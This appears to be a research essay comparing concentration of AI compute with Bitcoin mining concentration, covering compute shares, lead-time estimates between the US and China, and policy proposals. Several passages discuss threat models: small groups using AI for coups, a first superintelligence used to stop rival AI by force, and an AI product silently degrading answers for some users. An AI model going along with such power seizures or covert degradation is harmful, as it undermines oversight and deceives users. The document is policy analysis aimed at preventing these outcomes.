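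Going by Epoch AI's figures, the laws already seem to miss most of a laboratory's compute use. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to run models for users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments, not to the final training runs for the models it releases. This gap may not matter much for identifying a risky model, but it matters a great deal for judging how powerful a company is, because a laboratory with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many experiments, or copies of its models, without training anything larger.

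A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also considers a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. Like a majority of hashrate, this relative threshold moves with the industry, but it compares models with each other and doesn't measure any company's share of total compute.

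### Proposals that deal with concentration itself

Most recent proposals try to create alternatives to the largest companies. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers in California. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in early 2026 the EU changed the rules of its supercomputing program so that the program could help fund them. If each chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, like Google's TPUv7, all five together would have about as much compute as Colossus 2 has now. That would be a real gain for European researchers but would barely change the largest owners' shares.

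Competition authorities have focused on the cloud companies. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, could affect other developers' access to compute. That July, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. Such rules could make it easier for customers to switch providers, but they wouldn't limit how many chips a provider owns.

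*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize control of a country, and recommends that developers share such capabilities with several independent parties. Sastry and colleagues had already considered a technical version of this idea, in which chips would carry out certain large training runs only if several parties agreed. Both proposals limit what one party can do alone, regardless of its share of computing power.

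Capping any company's share of AI compute would first require agreement on how to count the total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 9 percent of all the AI compute ever sold. Its share of the compute that was working was 11 percent if installation took three months, or 15 percent if it took six. Regulators could narrow this range by requiring companies to report their chips and cloud companies to identify their large customers. ChinaTalk recommends such a customer-identification rule, mainly so the US government can see how much compute Chinese companies rent.

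## Which mining lessons carry over to AI compute

Miners and AI laboratories both buy chips and electricity to get ahead of their rivals, but only miners work under software that adds up the computations and follows whoever has done the most. Very few people have published comparisons of the two, so most of those below appear to be new inferences. The exceptions are attributed by name.

### The line at one half

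Half of the total hashrate is a threshold because nodes follow the chain with the most work. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) derives the same threshold without assuming that any miner is honest. If one miner controls more than half of the hashrate, decentralized consensus is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior.

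AI compute has no majority rule like the one in proof-of-work mining. A company gains no special control when its share passes 50 percent, and a share just below that doesn't restrict what it can do.

Miners also combine their compute against a leader in a way that AI laboratories normally don't. A miner with 30 percent of the hashrate competes against the other 70 percent combined, because all honest miners extend the same chain. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 11 percent of working AI compute, but the owners of the other 89 percent weren't building one model together. Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI, and that mattered more to OpenAI. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* also considers miners who compete with separate chains. The largest miner's chain eventually stays ahead of every other, so a miner with 30 percent would beat rivals with 25, 25 and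 20. This is unrealistic for Bitcoin, because the losers would leave and the currency would probably collapse. But AI laboratories normally do work separately, so a laboratory's ratio to its strongest rival is more informative than its share of the total.

A miner has power only while its machines are running. Budish calls Nakamoto's form of trust memoryless because its security at any moment depends on the computing power at work at that moment. AI compute, by contrast, produces a trained model that its owner can keep using after the machines are put to other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version of this idea in which whoever first builds a superintelligent AI uses it to stop all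 other AI programs by force.

This resembles a majority miner that orphans every rival block, except that the miner can shut others out only while it keeps its majority. In the AI scenario, being ahead once might be enough. The scenario is supported only by argument, but if it is right, a lead of a few months in AI could matter more than a few months of majority hashrate in mining.

### How much time a lead in compute buys

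Suppose one actor has $k$ times as much compute as its rival, and both multiply theirs by $g$ every year. The leader had as much as the rival has now $t$ years ago, where $g^t = k$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With $k = 2$ and $g = 2.5$, the lead is 0.76 years, or about nine months. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measured total capacity instead and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. With the same $k$, that faster growth shortens the lead to seven months.

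The ratio between American and Chinese compute depends on what one compares. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) finds that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1 between the two countries and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the ratio between the countries at roughly 7 to 1. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Under the formula, these ratios give leads of very different lengths.

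| What is compared | Ratio | Lead at 2.5× growth | Lead at 3.3× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| The two countries, Wang's figure | 7 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| The two countries, Parrack's figure | 9 | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 | 3.5 years | 2.7 years |

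The lead in models is much shorter than the 2.9 years that the comparison of sites implies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

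Part of the difference arises because Horinger is only one site. By March 2026, Huawei had sold enough chips of Horinger's main type to fill more than eight such sites. The estimate for Horinger is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to a lead of 2.3 to 3.8 years. But comparing national totals still gives a lead of more than two years at the lower growth rate. Comparing single laboratories reduces the lead to 1.4 years, because US compute is divided among more rivals.

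Better algorithms explain more of it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is like multiplying everyone's compute by another 2.8 a year. If improvements reached both sides at the same time, the formula would become

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln 2.8}$$

For two labs with a ratio of 3.5, this gives about eight months. The assumption favors the follower because leading companies keep some of their methods secret.

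A trailing AI developer can also copy the leader, whereas a miner can't copy a rival's hashrate. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts thought this was not the only explanation for their progress. Parrack warns that distillation, stolen models or copied algorithms could erase much or all of the American lead overnight.

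The lag also depends on release policy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model to paying customers on October 23 and promised a downloadable version by November 4. The lag was therefore 52 days when customers could first use the model and 64 when they could download it. It had grown to 93 by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap inside the companies could be larger.

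Three months is at the low end of the published estimates. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. Even a ten-month lag is much shorter than the ratio of national compute would suggest.

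Extra compute is still useful when the gap between models is small, because it lets a country run more copies of its models. Measuring a lead in months of model quality leaves out this advantage. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the increase, while the number of copies a country can run grows in direct proportion to its compute. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, China spent half its compute on research, and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

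### Thorn's claim that AI may decentralize

In 2026 the cryptocurrency analyst Alex Thorn claimed that AI may decentralize while Bitcoin mining centralizes. Mining is more centralized than it was in 2017, but pools were already about as concentrated in 2023 as they are now.

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but access to good models has spread, since anyone can download one that is a few months behind the best. Thorn could therefore be right about models but not about chips. Access to models still depends on a few companies continuing to publish them, and running many copies takes many chips.

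*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) applies the measures of mining concentration to Bittensor, an AI network that pays participants in its own token for AI services. It calculates the HHI, the shares of the largest holders and the smallest number of wallets that would have to collude for a majority. These measures make sense for Bittensor because a majority can take over its consensus, as with Bitcoin. The same calculation for OpenAI and Google would describe the market but would not identify a point at which anyone gains control.

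### Risk that rises gradually

In mining, the danger grows well before an attacker controls half of the network's computing power. Research on coups suggests something similar could be true of political power. *AI-enabled coups* points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

A company or government that others believe to be far ahead in AI could gain some of the influence of a real lead. In Newman's model of mining, the bribe an attacker has to pay falls almost to zero when everyone expects the attacker to win. Kraken stopped accepting Monero deposits because of a majority of mining power that Qubic probably never held for a full day. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of armed forces, draws on research showing that military units decide whether to comply partly by looking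 for signs of who is in control and who will support them.

Mining's percentage thresholds don't carry over to AI regulation, however. A merchant can calculate the size of attacker that a given number of confirmations protects against, but nobody can do the same for the chance that a company with a given share of AI compute will do serious harm. That chance depends on the company's models, its intentions and everyone else's defenses.

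*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related objection to treating concentration as a danger in itself. Anyone who predicts that concentration will lead to catastrophe must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it would fail. Mining history supports this. GHash.IO's majority led to no known attack, while attackers used much smaller amounts of rented hashrate to steal from exchanges.

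### Which layer decides

Counting machine owners made Bitcoin look far more dispersed than counting pool operators did. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap has a general cause. If people can divide, combine, transfer and reuse a resource, a large stock of it can sustain influence for a long time without a matching new expense in every period. The same properties let one controller appear as many separate participants. Mining hardware, money and storage are the paper's examples of such resources.

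AI chips have these properties too, so we should expect the same confusion about who controls them. But mining chips and AI chips both go out of date, so an owner who wants to keep its position for ten years has to replace its stock several times. Lasting influence therefore costs more than the theorem suggests.

Some AI data centers are already hard to classify by country. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Whether such a data center counts as American or Chinese depends on whether it is classified by its chips or by the model its customers use.

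Which layer of control matters depends on the kind of abuse. A cloud company can switch a laboratory off, but the laboratory normally chooses what to train, much as a pool operator chooses the transactions for machines it doesn't own. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. If three people inside a company have sole access to its strongest model, adding another company to the market does little to limit what those three can do.

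*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* suggests a better test than counting market shares. Dividing up computing power protects a country only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering from an abuse. Suppose a government could replace a laboratory that defied it with either of two others, but both rent from the same cloud company. Even if each of the three laboratories has a third of the market, the cloud company can block both replacements by itself. This test would also have revealed Bitcoin's hidden dependencies, such as the custodian that appeared to hold the rewards of five pools.

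### Chips that keep their value

An attack that ruined Bitcoin would also destroy the value of the attacker's ASICs. But if a laboratory misused rented AI chips and lost its customers, the cloud company could rent the same chips to another laboratory. An ASIC owner therefore risks the value of its hardware by serving a suspicious renter, while a cloud company needs some other reason to refuse one, such as the law or its reputation.

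Miners on the Pearl Network, a blockchain, perform matrix multiplication, the main operation in running an AI model, so the same computation can secure the ledger and serve a customer. Critics of such designs object that an attacker could sell the useful output and so be paid to attack. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, replies that honest miners can sell their output too.

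Suppose a block pays $3,000, a computation costs $1, and AI output sells for $1 a unit. In Pass's illustrative figures, each computation produces 0.77 units of hashrate and 0.77 units of AI output. Miners join until they make no profit, which happens at 10,000 units of hashrate. An attacker who wants to match them must spend $13,000 on 13,000 computations but can sell the output for $10,000, so the attack costs $3,000 per block, the same amount the block pays. If the work had no other use, the block payment would support only 3,000 units of hashrate, and matching that would also cost $3,000. Useful work makes each unit of hashrate cheaper, but honest miners respond by adding more hashrate, so the attack costs the same.

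Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, but it uses the same free-entry logic as Budish. That logic establishes that the flow cost remains. The stock cost is harder to preserve because the attacker could return the chips to ordinary AI work the next day.

An AI company can also lose its brand, which is probably the closer equivalent of an ASIC because it has no other use and a scandal can destroy it. Budish likewise compares the attacker's ruined machines to the brand of a firm that cheats its customers. But the risk of losing a brand deters only abuses that customers would punish, and it does little to deter somebody who expects to stop needing customers.

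The law can supply the missing stock cost. Budish asks whether a currency can be secure without help from the courts, but AI companies have always been subject to them. A court can fine a company, imprison its managers or seize a data center, so most kinds of abuse are easier to deter in AI than in mining. This deterrent fails against an attempt to take over the government, because the abuser would be attacking the courts as well.

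### How fast anyone can leave

A miner can leave a pool by entering a different server address, and the pool's hashrate falls at once. Customers can leave an AI company almost as easily. The company then loses income, but it keeps control of the chips it rents until it can no longer pay for them.

Customers also have few providers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through APIs in 2025, and raises the concern that a failure at one of them could affect many businesses at once. A business that can accept a model from three to ten months ago can instead run an open-weight model on rented machines, without needing anyone's continued permission to use it.

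Cloud companies are the ones that could cut off a laboratory's compute. They are few, and long contracts may bind them, like Core Scientific's 12-year agreement to supply CoreWeave. Some have also formed partnerships with the laboratories they would have to cut off. The nearest equivalent in Bitcoin would be a mining pool whose members had committed their machines for a decade and owned part of the pool.

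Abusing a mining pool or a government normally requires the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group could use AI to carry out a coup without the many conspirators that earlier coups needed. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, leaders would no longer have to worry about those people leaving. So the check that reduced GHash.IO's share could weaken as AI becomes more capable, even if the same people still own the chips.

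### Public blocks and private models

The Monero volunteers could study Qubic's campaign because every accepted block is public. An AI laboratory, however, can train a model, use it internally for months and never release it. Satellite images can't reveal what a data center's chips are computing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that companies using unreleased models internally could develop advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis without the democratic checks that apply to states.

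Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a less dramatic abuse, an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some of its product's answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Researchers criticized the secrecy, and the company reversed the policy. Eyal and Sirer expected similar abuses from a majority miner, such as quietly discarding a few of a rival's blocks. A miner who suspects this can at least count its orphan blocks, but a user who gets a poor answer usually can't tell whether the model could have done better.

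Anthropic's reversal shows that reputation can restrain an AI company, as it restrained GHash.IO, as long as people know what the company is doing. In mining, the ledger provides that information, but for AI it would have to come from disclosure. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities and how they use their compute, and that they check models for secret loyalties. Independent auditors could make these reports more reliable, but outsiders would still depend on someone with access, whereas anyone with a node can check a block.

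### Refusing what the strongest party produces

Users defeated SegWit2x because coins are worth something only if other people accept them. An AI company that wants to sell its products also depends on other people's acceptance. Governments, schools and businesses can refuse to use its models, and without paying customers it will eventually lose its chips.

But some uses of AI don't need anybody's acceptance. A bank can reject a model as a product and still have its systems broken into by someone using that model. This is the most important difference between AI and mining. A majority miner can do almost nothing to people who don't use the currency, and people who do use it can leave.

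Refusal also works better for people who have their own alternative. Nakamoto advised businesses that receive frequent payments to run their own nodes, and several AI proposals have a similar purpose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. It also recommends oversight bodies that can demand documents and testimony. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own large computers but concedes that it won't match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

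The lead-time formula gives a rough estimate that such a commons would be about 14 months behind a leading laboratory if it had a tenth of the laboratory's compute and the same algorithms. That might be good enough to check the leader's claims and to keep public services running without the leader. It would probably not be enough to defend against whatever the leader's newest model could do.

### When a state takes over

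China closed most of its Bitcoin mines within weeks in 2021, which suggests that governments can act quickly against AI data centers too. The largest data centers are easier to find than most mines, use more power, and need cooling and networks that the owner can't move by truck. A government can also give orders to the cloud company or AI lab without needing access to the machines.

Such orders could create a lead in compute without any new chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading laboratories together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If the United States had combined their compute in one project, it would have been 1.4 years ahead of OpenAI in compute. Parrack considers the opposite possibility, that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. A law triggered only when companies buy more chips would miss both cases.

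Mining history is weak evidence about whether a state would misuse AI compute. No state is known to have misused hashrate, and China never used its miners to attack Bitcoin, but a state gains little from rewriting a payment ledger it would rather ban. A state could, however, use AI compute immediately for its military, policing or propaganda.

The law is an imperfect check because the government that could seize an abusive company's machines might also abuse them. Bitcoin's hashrate recovered from China's mining ban because miners could move to other countries. About three quarters of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States in early 2025, so the rest of the world would have had little capacity to replace it if it were lost.

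### Waiting, undoing and disabling

Exchanges made themselves safer by waiting for more confirmations, which they could do without anyone's permission. A hospital or ministry can likewise wait before relying on a new model. But waiting helps an exchange because honest miners add blocks in the meantime, whereas a delay makes an AI model safer only if somebody uses the time to test it. Parrack applies the idea to the whole industry and argues that the United States can accept running frontier research below full speed, partly because laboratories need the time to secure their models against theft.

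Another possibility is the sunset clause proposed in *The Digital Gorilla*, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions expires after a set time. A checkpoint instead makes old entries in a ledger permanent, but both keep one bad period from determining everything that follows.

Some checks in mining have no good AI equivalent. After Litecoin's fork in 2026, the pools could abandon 13 invalid blocks because the nodes still had the valid history. Once thieves have copied a model, nobody can undo the theft, and no agreement among honest developers can make the copies stop working.

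The threat to change the hash function is just as hard to reproduce for AI compute. Changing the function makes specialized mining machines useless, but an AI chip can run any model whose computations it supports. The closest equivalent would be a remote shutdown switch built into the chips, though outsiders might be able to use it too, as with Antbleed.
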